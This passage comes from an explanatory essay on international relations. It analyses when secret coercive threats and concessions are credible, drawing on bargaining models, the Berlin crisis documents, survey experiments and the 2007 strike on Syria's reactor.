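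For example, a leader might stand to gain 30 from a concession but be unwilling to carry out his threat. If he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the target will refuse, his expected gain from bluffing is 0.6 × 30 = 18. In public, he also has a 40 percent chance of incurring an audience cost, so the bluff is worthwhile only if that cost is below 45. In secret, he loses nothing if the target refuses, so the bluff is worthwhile even if he expects it to fail most of the time.

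Suppose there are 90 such disputes, and the coercer is serious in 45 of them. If every coercer threatens in secret, the target should put a threat's credibility at 45 in 90, or 0.5. If the threats must be public and audience costs deter 40 of the 45 bluffers, 50 threats remain, of which 45 are serious, so the credibility of a public threat is 0.9. This could explain the gap in credibility in the worked example, even if no one considers private messages inherently less sincere.

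With the same figures, the extra bluffing under secrecy causes no additional fighting, but it leads more governments to give things up to coercers that would have done nothing. Suppose that 40 percent of targets refuse whichever kind of threat they receive, perhaps because they value the disputed thing more than the coercer realises. Serious coercers then carry out 18 threats under either system. Targets make 54 concessions in secret compared with 30 in public, and bluffers receive 27 of the secret concessions but only 3 of the public ones.

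Publicity might even cause more fighting, since it can trap a leader who would otherwise have backed down. But nothing in this example limits the number of secret bluffers. If three coercers bluffed for every one that was serious, credibility would fall to 0.25, and a target that would have to give up 30 would refuse them all. Serious coercers would then have trouble getting targets to believe their private threats.

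### Why refusing is cheaper too

Secrecy also makes it easier to refuse a demand, which is the main objection to treating it as an advantage for the coercer. The target's leader can refuse without his citizens learning that he has put them at risk, so the opposition can't ask why he did it. If the punishment comes, he may be able to present it as unprovoked aggression, because nobody outside his circle knows he had a chance to avoid it.

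The simple inequality leaves this out. Let b be the domestic blame that falls on a leader who refuses a demand and then suffers the punishment. The target concedes when

p × (W + b) > v + h.

The value of b may be close to zero in secret, but in public it could be large enough to reverse the result. When h was 65, only the secret demand worked, because in public the leader expected to lose 90 by resisting and 95 by conceding. If he also expects b to be 10, his expected loss from resisting in public rises to 99, and he concedes to the public demand too. An estimate that includes only humiliation can therefore exaggerate the benefit of secrecy.

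But some publics reward a leader for refusing, and the American experiment by Dafoe and colleagues suggests that people may become more willing to fight after a rival has hurt them. If citizens would applaud a refusal, secrecy removes that reward and makes conceding more attractive. Citizens who fear war more than they mind submission, as many did in Nguyen Cao's Japanese survey, would presumably blame a leader more if refusing led to war. The same public might well change its mind once the rival attacked or imposed tariffs.

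The coercer can also make refusal worse for the target by going public if the private demand fails. With the original numbers and h at 40, a target that refuses in secret and then receives a credible public demand will concede and lose 70, when it could have conceded earlier and lost 30. Even if the coercer would do nothing else after a private refusal, the target should accept the secret demand if it sees more than a 43 percent chance of the dispute becoming public. The humiliation that makes public demands hard to accept then helps the coercer by giving the target a reason to concede in secret. However, a coercer that plans to go public gives up much of its freedom to drop the matter quietly.

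### When both governments commit in public

So far the target could only hand over everything or nothing, but most disputes allow something in between. A government can withdraw some of its troops, or withdraw them part of the way. Ahmer Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu studied such disputes in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009) and found that leaders can use public commitments as bargaining leverage even when neither side has private information.

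Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, so each expects 40 from war. Both would therefore do at least as well from any division that gives each of them 40 or more. Now suppose the coercer's leader tells his public that he will accept no less than 55, and that breaking his word would do him so much harm that he would rather fight. The target must then give him 55 or go to war, and it gives him 55 because the 45 it keeps is better than the 40 it expects from fighting.

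The target's leader can do the same. If he has also promised his public at least 55, no division of 100 will satisfy both promises, and the two states fight even though each knows exactly how strong the other is. In Tarar and Leventoğlu's model, war becomes an equilibrium outcome when both sides use public commitments for leverage. They take this as a reason for secret negotiations. Their reason differs from Kurizaki's because the danger comes from what leaders have promised to win, whether or not their voters would find a foreign demand insulting.

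Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, then asked whether public commitments can still reveal a state's resolve, as they do in Fearon's theory, when the other side is uncertain about it. In their model, a dissatisfied state, here the coercer, has either high or low resolve, and the other state makes an offer without knowing which.

Suppose that war would reduce a determined coercer's payoff by 10, as before, but a less determined one's by 30, so that the less determined type expects only 20 from fighting. The target can offer 40, which either type will accept, or 20, which only the less determined type will accept. If the target thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the coercer is determined, it expects an average of 64 from the low offer, compared with a certain 60 from the high offer. It therefore makes the low offer, and there is a 40 percent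 chance of war.

A determined coercer would like to prevent this by making a public commitment that proves its resolve. But if a public vow to get 50 brought an offer of 50, the less determined coercer would make the same vow and get the same offer. To set itself apart, the determined coercer has to demand more than 60, which is the most the target would give up to avoid a war. The target then knows which coercer it faces, but no agreement is acceptable to both sides, so they fight.

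In this model, public commitments can prevent a war without revealing the coercer's resolve. Suppose both types of coercer vow to get at least 30. The less determined type will no longer accept 20, so the target's low offer must rise to 30, which reduces its expected return from gambling on that offer to 58. The target is better off offering 40 and avoiding war altogether.

If this is right, publicity may be worth less to a coercer than the high value of p in the worked example suggests. The public threat that best proves resolve may also leave no room for a settlement. But the result doesn't directly confirm Kurizaki's. Tarar and Leventoğlu count his private signals among the mechanisms that earlier scholars had studied almost entirely with indivisible goods, and they leave open whether their reasoning extends to those mechanisms. It is therefore unclear whether a secret threat would work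 equally well once the target can make a counter-offer.

Secrecy may still help when the disputed thing can be divided. In the worked example, the target loses 15 in substance by conceding half of what the coercer wants. If citizens resent any concession to a foreign threat as much as a complete one, conceding half in public brings the total loss to 55, and the leader has little reason to concede only half, or to concede at all. In secret, he can offer half at a loss of only 15 and see whether the coercer accepts.

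### Later models

*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) also questions how much publicity reveals, and its result holds regardless of which side moves first or how the two sides exchange offers. If a settlement must avert war for certain, audience costs never make the bargain vary with what the leaders privately know. They mainly affect how the gains from a peaceful settlement are distributed within each country. The result doesn't rule out audience costs revealing something in crises where war remains possible, and a threat usually depends on that possibility.

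*Essays in Information Economics and Political Economy* (Ding 2019) models a government that uses propaganda to encourage protests against a foreign state, in the hope of winning a concession. The foreign government will concede only if it thinks that the general public, and not just a nationalist minority, is protesting, but it can't tell who the protesters are. Propaganda brings out more protesters, but it may also make the turnout less informative about who is protesting. It is also risky, because an angry public is hard to calm down even after the foreign government has conceded.

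Ding's main example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia in May 1999, which killed three journalists. Chinese leaders condemned the United States on national television and encouraged protests. American officials knew about the encouragement but also recognised that much of the anger was real. President Clinton publicly apologised and promised an investigation, and the Chinese government then ended the protests.

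In that case, the government that stirred up its citizens was seeking a concession, but a government could use the same method to avoid making one. In Kurizaki's argument, the humiliation cost is a reason for the coercer to keep its demand secret. But the target's leader can publish the demand himself, which can raise his humiliation cost and make his refusal more believable. In the worked example, raising h from 40 to 65 is enough to defeat the public threat. The coercer therefore needs the target's cooperation to keep the demand secret, and will get it only if the target's leader prefers a quiet way out to a public reason to resist.

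Private messages can carry promises as well as threats. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) study reassurance between two groups whose members meet over successive generations. Some groups always choose conflict, while normal ones prefer peace if they expect the other side to be peaceful. Each person remembers only one earlier encounter, and may remember it wrongly. An older member of one group can give something up to send a private reassurance to a younger member of the other. The sacrifice has to be moderate, because hostile groups would imitate the message if it were too small and nobody would send the message if it were too large.

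In this model, private reassurance makes normal groups less likely to start fighting, but it doesn't shorten a conflict once it has begun. If there is even a small chance that messages will leak, a reassurance that succeeds and becomes public can lead later generations to settle into permanent peace, while one that fails publicly can leave them in permanent distrust. Even when neither happens, leaked failures can make conflicts last longer. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer public pledges where one known success will lead people to trust the other side, and private channels where it won't.

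## How a secret threat can be believed

Governments do act on private warnings, though it isn't obvious why they should take them seriously. A government that is bluffing can send one as easily as a government that means it. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered through diplomatic channels that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would harm German interests. No German leader had risked voters' disapproval by making the threat in public, and Germany had spent nothing to back up its words. Russia still expected Germany to support Austria, and according to a Russian diplomat it dropped the idea of declaring war because of the warning.

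Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, uses this episode to argue that words alone can inform an adversary, as long as a bluffer would have a reason not to say them. Theorists disagree about what that reason is, which matters for secret demands because some of the proposed reasons depend on other people hearing the threat.

### A reputation for honest diplomacy

A state that may need to be believed in later disputes has a reason to threaten only when it is serious. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in different disputes. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future.

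A reputation can deter a bluff just as an audience cost can. In the earlier example, an audience cost of 45 was enough to stop a leader from bluffing. If a failed bluff would instead lose him 45 in later disputes, he has just as much reason not to bluff, even though voters will never hear about it.

Secrecy probably makes that loss smaller. After a public bluff, every government can discount the state's next threat, but after a secret one only the target can, unless it tells others. It may well tell them, since a leader who has called a foreign bluff may want to boast about it. The target also has to be able to recognise a bluff. If the demand had no deadline, the coercer can claim that it has only postponed the punishment. A reputation for honesty therefore supports a secret threat best when the two governments deal with each other often and the threat is specific enough for the target to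 know whether the coercer kept its word.

Trager agrees that such reputations matter in general but doubts that they explain the events of 1876. Germany's reply was so noncommittal that nobody could have accused it of bluffing if it had later stayed out of a war.

### The damage a threat does

In Trager's account, Russia believed the German warning because giving it was risky for Germany. Germany had defeated France six years earlier, and the warning might have pushed Russia into an alliance with the French. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk.

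In most models, the target can only concede or refuse. In Trager's model, it can also prepare for a conflict, for example by finding allies, building arms or striking first. These preparations can hurt the coercer even if it never carries out its threat. Austria learned this after it threatened Russia during the Crimean War. Russia later colluded with France and Sardinia to strip Austria of northern Italy, and declined to renew the generous offers of cooperation in the Balkans it had once made to Austria.

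One of Trager's numerical examples shows how much a target can learn. He calls the threatening state the "Deterrer" because the target in his model is deciding whether to start something, but the same reasoning applies to a demand to stop. Before hearing anything, the target thinks there is a 14 percent chance that the coercer would fight over the issue. The coercer knows there is a 34 percent chance that the target would respond to a threat by preparing for war and attacking.

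That risk is enough to keep many bluffers quiet. Out of 100 coercers, 46 make the threat, including all 14 that would fight and 32 of the 86 that would not. A target that hears a threat raises its estimate of the chance that the coercer would fight from 14 percent to about 31 percent, and a target that hears nothing lowers it to zero. Although most threats are bluffs, the target backs down after 66 percent of them because it finds the risk of a fight too great. It never backs down without a threat.

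A secret threat can be believed only if the target is dangerous enough to deter some bluffers, but not so likely to resist that serious coercers keep quiet too. If the target's preparations would make no difference, every coercer will make the threat and the target will learn nothing from it. If the target is almost certain to resist, a serious coercer does better to attack without warning. Trager gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. A direct threat would most likely have led Iraq to mobilise its air defences instead of halting construction.

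This mechanism works equally well whether the demand is public or secret. But it offers little help to a powerful state that threatens a weak and isolated one, because the weak state can do little damage in return. The powerful state has to rely on the target knowing that it could easily bear the consequences of carrying out the threat.

A credible threat can also provoke an attack. In November 1941, the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China. Trager argues that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor because it believed the American threats and was unwilling to comply.

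### What the size of the demand reveals

In a bargaining model that Fearon published in 1995, the target learns nothing from the size of a demand, because every coercer would ask for as much as possible. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, changes some of the assumptions and finds that a large demand can be informative even when making it costs nothing, because a coercer that asks for everything gives up a better chance of getting a smaller concession.

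Suppose a coercer values a full concession at 100 and a half concession at 60, and would never fight. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the target would grant a full demand and a 70 percent chance that it would grant a half demand. A full demand is therefore worth 20 on average and a half demand 42, so it asks for half. A more determined coercer expects 65 from war, so it would rather fight than settle for half. It asks for everything, because it gets 100 if the target yields and 65 if it doesn't. Only the determined coercer makes the full demand, so the target can be sure that the threat is real.

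Two conditions must hold. The compromise must be worth something to a coercer that prefers it to war, so the target can't keep all the benefit of avoiding a fight. The larger demand must also be less likely to succeed, even when the target believes the threat. If the chance of a full concession rose from 20 to 50 percent in this example, a bluffer would expect 50 from the full demand and make it too.

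Trager finds this reasoning in the negotiations before the ground offensive of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days for the city and seven for the rest, which would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon much of its equipment. On February 23, American officials privately told Soviet mediators that they would not accept the slower timetable, and the Soviets passed this on. The Americans could probably have had the slower withdrawal without a fight, so refusing it was evidence that they were ready to invade. Iraq still rejected the faster timetable.

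This doesn't help make modest demands believable. In the equilibrium that Trager considers most typical, asking for a compromise makes the target think the coercer is more likely to accept even less. This complicates the case for secrecy, because the worked example suggested that secret demands are most useful when the target places little value on what it would give up. However, the target also needs less convincing to give up something it hardly values.

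### When exposure would hurt the sender

A leader can also make a private message believable by taking a political risk in sending it. Yarhi-Milo developed this argument for reassurances between enemies. If a leader faces strong opposition at home to any deal with an enemy, a private offer gives the enemy something it could leak to embarrass him. An insincere leader would have less reason to take that risk, so the offer is more believable than the same offer from a leader whose public wouldn't mind.

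This is harder to apply to threats. Many voters would be pleased to learn that their leader had been tough with a rival in private, and in that case a leak would not hurt him. A leak would hurt a leader whose voters or allies oppose confrontation, but the target may expect that opposition to stop him from carrying out the threat.

The risk of exposure therefore seems to add more credibility to the coercer's assurance than to its threat. A leader whose public wants to punish the target takes a real risk when he privately promises to lift sanctions. That risk partly offsets the weakness of secret promises, at least while he remains in office.

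### Secret actions that intelligence services can see

A coercer can also back up its words with an action that the target will notice but the public won't. For example, the target's intelligence service can detect a flow of weapons or advisers and report it to a few officials. *Covert Communication*, by Carson and Yarhi-Milo, argues that leaders have used covert action to convey their intentions and coerce adversaries. President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia is one of the episodes behind the argument, and the case studies are the Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War.

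Carson and Yarhi-Milo give three reasons why a secret action might be convincing. The sender commits money and equipment that it can't recover. It also risks provoking the other side to escalate. And its leader risks trouble at home if opponents of the policy find out.

O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the case studies persuasive but points out that open intervention usually involves more of all these costs. A leader who chooses to act covertly might therefore seem unwilling to do more. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, said that covert actions were designed "so that these things did not explode in the President's face". A target that knows this may expect the president to retreat if the operation is exposed.

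Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that the target's reading of a covert action depends on what else the sender could have done. If open intervention was out of the question, the target will compare the covert action with diplomacy or with doing nothing, and see it as a sign of determination. O'Rourke accepts this for places such as Eastern Europe, where an American invasion could have started a world war. But she counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six open ones, and she thinks that in most of the covert cases American leaders could have invaded but considered the stakes too low. In Guatemala in 1954, for example, policymakers knew that an invasion had a better chance of success but still chose the covert option. The target of such an operation could reasonably conclude that Washington's commitment was limited.

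O'Rourke also asks how a target would know that a covert operation was a message, since governments have many other reasons to hide what they do. A coercer that has made a secret demand can easily solve this by having its envoy tell the target what to look for. But the action still has to be evidence that the coercer will carry out the punishment it threatens. Shipping rifles to rebels shows that a government is willing to arm them, but it is much weaker evidence that the same government will bomb or impose an embargo.

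### What worried the White House about Berlin

These theories explain how a target could believe a private threat, but they don't show how often targets do. The most detailed evidence comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. American, British and French forces held the western part of the city, more than 100 miles inside communist East Germany. In November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly gave them six months to leave. He later dropped this ultimatum but issued another in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August, and in October Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

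Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used the roughly 18,000 declassified documents mentioned earlier to work out which Soviet signals had worried Washington. They took private statements from 3,977 State Department documents, mainly classified cables reporting conversations to Washington, and public statements from 10,715 American translations of broadcasts and press releases. Another 3,726 internal White House documents recorded how officials interpreted the Soviet signals.

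The researchers divided the documents into passages of 300 words and coded about 1,900 of them by hand. They looked for signs that the Soviets were willing to use force over Berlin or, in the White House papers, that officials thought the Soviets were willing. They counted vague threats as well as explicit ones. They then trained a statistical model on the wording of these passages and used it to classify the other 35,000. To measure actions, they searched the *New York Times* and found 91 hostile events. In 81 of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped or held up military convoys and transports.

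Finally, they compared the signals in each week with the number of White House documents that expressed concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5 a week. Their April 2018 draft gives these long-run effects when it counts only statements by senior Soviet figures:

| One additional signal | Increase in White House documents expressing concern |
|---|---|
| Hostile action | 12 to 15 percent |
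| Private threat | 5 to 8 percent |
| Public threat | 2 to 3 percent, too small to rule out chance |

Katagiri and Min think that private threats had more effect because they were easier to interpret. Public statements have to serve several audiences, and the Soviet ones varied more in how threatening they were. They cite the 1973 Middle East war, when the United States publicly put its forces on high alert to impress Moscow, but many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Private letters avoid some of this confusion. In October 1961, Kennedy welcomed a secret correspondence with Khrushchev because it could be "free from the polemics of the 'cold war' debate".

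The evidence that private threats mattered is stronger than the evidence that they mattered more than public ones. The estimate for senior officials' public threats is so imprecise that their true effect could have been as large as that of private threats. Officials may also have written more about Soviet resolve in some weeks simply because more cables about it had reached them. The researchers partly address this by testing whether one week's signals predicted the next week's concern, and they get largely the same results.

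Khrushchev's central demand was public, which is a bigger problem for the case for secret demands. His private threats repeated and clarified it, so the study can't show how Washington would have judged a demand made only in private. The study also covers just one government's reading of one adversary, and the White House had embassies, translators and intelligence agencies to help it interpret what it heard.

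The study measures how determined the Soviets seemed to American officials, not whether the Americans gave way, so it doesn't show whether actions win more concessions than words. Khrushchev's threats plainly worried the White House, but they did not get Western forces out of Berlin. Still, if it takes actions to convince a target, a coercer may find it hard to be both secret and believable, because the most convincing actions are often public.

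### How much credibility secrecy costs

Researchers can compare public and private threats more directly in surveys, because they can keep everything else the same. In a conjoint experiment, they vary several details of a scenario at random and estimate the effect of each one separately. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports a conjoint experiment in which Americans judged whether a country in a crisis was likely to stand firm. Both public and private threats made respondents think the country was more likely to do so. Public threats had a slightly larger effect, and the difference varied in ways that suggested domestic audience costs were the reason.

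Another conjoint experiment with American respondents found almost no evidence that making a threat in public rather than in private affected its credibility. Precise threats were more credible than vague ones, which is encouraging for secret demands because a private threat can be as precise as a public one. Threats that a leader justified by appealing to reputation were less credible.

The survey respondents were ordinary citizens who learned about the private threats from a researcher. A real foreign minister has to wonder whether the envoy speaks for his president, and whether the president has made the same threat to others without carrying it out. Even so, neither the surveys nor the Berlin documents suggest that secrecy destroys a threat's credibility. The drop in credibility from 0.9 to 0.5 assumed in the earlier worked example now looks pessimistic for a single threat from a government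 with a decent record. If credibility fell by only 0.1 and the threatened damage were still 100, secrecy would give the target more reason to concede whenever it spared the leader humiliation worth more than 10.

However, the surveys can't measure what happens if governments respond to secrecy by bluffing more. Respondents have no experience of empty private threats, but officials do, and they will take the next one less seriously. The loss of credibility is therefore probably small for a coercer that seldom makes private threats and has carried out the ones it made to this target, but it could easily be as large as the example assumed for one that often makes them and doesn't follow through.

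## How a concession is kept hidden and checked

A leader who privately agrees to a demand still has to get his government to carry it out. The secret becomes harder to keep because his subordinates will wonder why their orders have changed, and the coercer will want proof that he has kept his word.

### Who has to know

Governments can limit a secret to a few people if they try hard enough. In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert. In *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) used interviews with about two dozen officials to reconstruct how Israel and the United States kept the discovery secret. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert briefed his predecessors one at a time, and his ministers and security chiefs signed secrecy agreements. In Washington, a group deliberately given a dull name, the Drafting Committee, worked out what to do. Its members did not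 circulate the options on government computers and could not take relevant documents out of the White House Situation Room. Israeli officials believed that very few senior people in Syria knew the reactor existed.

This kind of caution can lead to worse decisions. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, point out that governments need many people to communicate to plan and carry out a policy, and outsiders may observe them doing it. Restricting that communication protects the secret but can make the policy much less effective. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA in 2007, later described a trade-off between better analysis of the Syrian reactor and the secrecy needed to prevent a wider war, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011).

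More people have to act on a concession than on a demand, but most of them need to know only what to do, not why. Thousands of workers can see that a project has stopped without knowing that a foreign government demanded it. The people who know the reason will normally include the leader, his closest advisers and whoever runs the project. If the army or the finance ministry could block the change, some senior officials there will have to know too. On the coercer's side, the people who know include the envoy and the intelligence officers who check the result.

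### Cover stories

A leader who stops a secret activity can deny that it ever existed to anyone who didn't know about it. In a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official said that Iran had halted a secret programme to design a nuclear warhead and had never admitted it. Whatever made Iran stop, its leaders did not have to explain the decision to citizens who had never heard of the programme.

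A leader who halts a well-known project has to give a reason. A technical delay is easy to believe, since ambitious projects often run late. But people will eventually ask when work will resume, and the coercer may suspect that it will. A shortage of money can explain a permanent cancellation, although critics may notice if the government is spending freely on everything else. The leader can also present the halt as his own choice, made to promote peace or economic growth. Quek and Johnston's Chinese respondents approved of both reasons, so this explanation might even make him more popular.

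The engineers will know whether there really was a technical problem, and they may talk. And if a leader praises a project on Monday and cancels it on Thursday, few people will believe he simply changed his mind. A coercer that wants the concession to look voluntary therefore has to set a deadline that leaves time for a believable change of policy, but the target can use that time to stall.

### Why the coercer might talk

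A coercer that has won a concession has good reasons to boast about it. Its leader wants credit at home, and other states might take the next threat more seriously. Officials can get some of that credit without openly breaking a promise of secrecy. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments in which messages from anonymous officials raised support for covert action more than messages from named sources did, apparently because people inferred that the action had succeeded. Its findings suggest that a leak to a friendly journalist could be politically useful even if the government never confirms the story.

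Yet governments sometimes keep a rival's secrets for decades. During the Korean War, American intelligence agencies found that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, with Soviet pilots flying combat missions every day. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019) recounts that the Soviet Union expected the Americans to notice, and that the Americans kept quiet for about half a century.

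Austin Carson, who co-wrote *Covert Communication*, explains this in his book *Secret Wars*. Both governments wanted to keep the war limited, and both feared that hawks at home would demand escalation if they learned that Americans and Russians were already fighting. Carson compares the two governments to actors who share a backstage that the audience can't see. By saying nothing, each also showed the other that it wanted to avoid a bigger war. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations, he advises rivals to resist the temptation to expose each other for a public relations win.

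Carson's argument applies only partly to secret demands. In Korea, exposure could have trapped both governments in a war that neither wanted. Exposing a concession mainly hurts the target's leader, so the coercer has less reason to stay silent. The coercer does risk losing the concession if it talks, because a humiliated leader may restart the project to save himself. But if the target has already destroyed whatever the coercer objected to, the coercer can boast and still keep what it won, so its silence is least reliable when the concession is hardest to reverse. Carson limits his theory to wars that could plausibly escalate, and says that other considerations often explain secrecy in peacetime.

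Some coercers have their own reasons to keep quiet. In the same interview, Carson describes research with Allison Carnegie which found that American leaders withheld intelligence about some countries' nuclear programmes because they feared that publicity would encourage other states to start their own. But dependable silence has a drawback that Carson calls moral hazard. If governments expect rivals to keep their violations secret, they may be more willing to commit them.

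### Israel's silence after the 2007 strike

Olmert wanted the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor. President Bush decided instead to send an envoy with an ultimatum requiring President Bashar al-Assad to start dismantling the reactor, overseen by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Olmert objected that Assad would stall until the reactor was running, when an attack could contaminate the Euphrates. On the night of September 5, eight Israeli aircraft took off and destroyed it.

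Israel then said nothing about the strike. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the Israeli military thought he might not retaliate if Israel didn't corner him by claiming credit. Israeli officials described this silence as leaving him a "zone of denial". Bush suggested going public, but Olmert wanted "total secrecy", according to passages of Bush's memoir quoted in Ynetnews' *Bush book sheds light on Israeli strike in Syria*. Israel also asked Egypt and Jordan not to comment.

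Syria's state news agency announced that air defences had driven off Israeli planes and that they had dropped some munitions in the desert without doing any damage. Three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations still insisted that they had bombed nothing. The accounts conflicted, but Andrew Tabler, a Syria specialist who was then in Damascus, told Makovsky that Syrians believed the regime. Syria did not strike back.

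Israel immediately acknowledged its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack (Chachko 2018, *The Al-Kibar Strike*). Israel stayed silent about its 2007 strike on Syria's reactor, and few states criticised it. That silence can't be the whole reason, however, because governments still said little after American officials released detailed evidence in April 2008 (Arms Control Association, *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*).

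The episode is good evidence that silence can help a humiliated leader avoid retaliating, but much weaker evidence that it can help him comply with a demand. Israel made no demand, and by the time it fell silent Assad had no reactor left to give up. He only had to refrain from starting a war he might have lost. Accepting Bush's ultimatum would have required him to order his officials to dismantle a project they had worked on for years.

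The American silence was also conditional. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to reveal that North Korea had helped build the reactor, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice argued for silence to protect nuclear talks with North Korea, and she prevailed. Seven months later, the administration decided that the risk of Syrian retaliation had receded and that disclosure could "advance a number of policy objectives". One of these was to press North Korea, in the same talks, for a fuller account of its nuclear activities.

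Israel did not officially admit the strike until March 2018, but signs of it had been emerging for years. Israeli aircraft had dropped fuel tanks with Hebrew markings in Turkey, and senior politicians had hinted at the operation in interviews. Shmuel Even, in INSS's *What Happened to Israel's Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?* (2018), mainly blames leaks for ending Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying its strikes in Syria. A few months of silence may be enough to get past the moment when a leader feels he has to retaliate, but a leader who has secretly given something up may need silence for as long as he is in office.

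### What a leak does to the arithmetic

The earlier condition for a secret concession assumed that nobody would find out. Let ℓ be the chance that the deal becomes public, and k the extra penalty that the leader pays for having hidden it. If the story comes out, he suffers both the original humiliation h and the penalty k. The target then concedes when

p × W > v + ℓ(h + k).

Suppose again that the threatened damage W is 100, the thing demanded is worth 30, the humiliation cost is 40, and a secret threat has a credibility of 0.5. Let k be 20. The target expects to lose 50 by refusing and 30 + 60ℓ by conceding, so secrecy stops working once the chance of exposure passes one third. Changing one number at a time gives different limits:

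| Change to the example | Highest chance of exposure at which the target still concedes |
|---|---|
| None | 33 percent |
| No penalty for hiding the deal (k = 0) | 50 percent |
| Greater humiliation (h = 65) | 24 percent |
| More credible secret threat (p = 0.8) | 83 percent |

The third row describes the target from the earlier example that gave in only to a secret demand. Secrecy is therefore most necessary when a leak would do the most damage, and the two governments then have to guard the secret more closely.

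The risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know about the deal and with time. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the total risk passes one third once 41 people know. If the chance of exposure is instead 5 percent a year, the total risk passes one third in the eighth year. At that rate, a leader who expects to retire after four years faces a risk of only 19 percent while in office, so he may accept a deal that a younger dictator would refuse.

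A secret concession also lets the coercer threaten to reveal it. In the example, the leader would lose 60 if the concession were exposed, which is more than the expected loss of 50 that persuaded him to give in. The coercer could therefore demand something else in exchange for its silence. So the target needs an assurance that the coercer will keep the concession secret, as well as an assurance about its actions.

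### Whether citizens punish secrecy

The size of k depends on how much people mind secrecy. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, tested this in three survey experiments with 3,000 American adults in total. Respondents read about the United States intervening against a foreign dictator or in a civil war. In some versions the government told the public about the operation, and in others it kept the operation completely secret.

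Secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in two of the experiments and by 0.9 points in the third, where respondents read that military experts saw no advantage in secrecy. But once respondents learned how the operation had turned out, the penalty for secrecy fell to about 0.2 to 0.5 points. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points. Across the analyses, the outcome mattered 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as the secrecy.

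This suggests k may be small if the deal turns out well. But the respondents were judging a secret attempt to impose America's will on somebody else. A leader who secretly gave in to a foreign threat would have more trouble calling the result a success, unless he could persuade people that he had prevented a war.

A later experiment is closer to his situation. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found that Americans generally disliked secret negotiations but accepted them more readily when secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less readily when the government was trying to avoid criticism at home. A target's leader would hide a concession for that last reason, so k is probably larger for him than the earlier experiments imply. He would do better to say that secrecy made a peaceful settlement possible,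 if that is believable.

Secrecy can also make a deal harder to carry out if the public later learns about it. Bjola (2014), in *Secret Diplomacy and the "Dirty Hand" Problem*, notes that negotiators may overestimate what they can get past domestic opponents, a common explanation for the failure of the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israelis and Palestinians. In a talk summarised in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*, Mikhail Troitskiy suggests briefing legislators and other important people in confidence so that a deal doesn't take them by surprise. This might reduce k, since the leader could say he had consulted them, but every additional person he briefs increases ℓ.

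### Checking a concession nobody can see

Keeping a concession secret makes it easier for the target to cheat without being caught. The coercer can't rely on journalists or opposition politicians to report that the government has resumed work it promised to stop, because they don't know about the promise. Sending inspectors to check increases the risk that the concession will be exposed.

Suppose that a target which cheats and gets caught faces the same threat as one that refuses. Let d be the chance of catching it. Whether it complies or cheats, its leader runs the same risk that the deal will leak. He therefore prefers complying to cheating only if

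d × p × W > v.

With the original numbers, the coercer needs at least a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat. It also has to keep the chance of exposure below one third, or the target will refuse to make the deal at all. The following figures for three kinds of monitoring are invented, but they illustrate how difficult it can be to do both:

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of exposure | Loss from complying | Loss from cheating | Loss from refusing | Result |
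|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence only | 40 percent | 10 percent | 36 | 26 | 50 | Agrees and cheats |
| Private inspection | 70 percent | 30 percent | 48 | 53 | 50 | Complies |
| Large international inspection | 90 percent | 50 percent | 60 | 75 | 50 | Refuses |

A more credible threat makes weaker monitoring sufficient. If p rises to 0.8, a 38 percent chance of catching a cheat is enough.

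Inspection can also put the target at risk, whether or not the deal is secret. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory has closed may also learn how to attack the base around it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better technology doesn't necessarily help, because small satellites and artificial intelligence can improve spying as well as monitoring.

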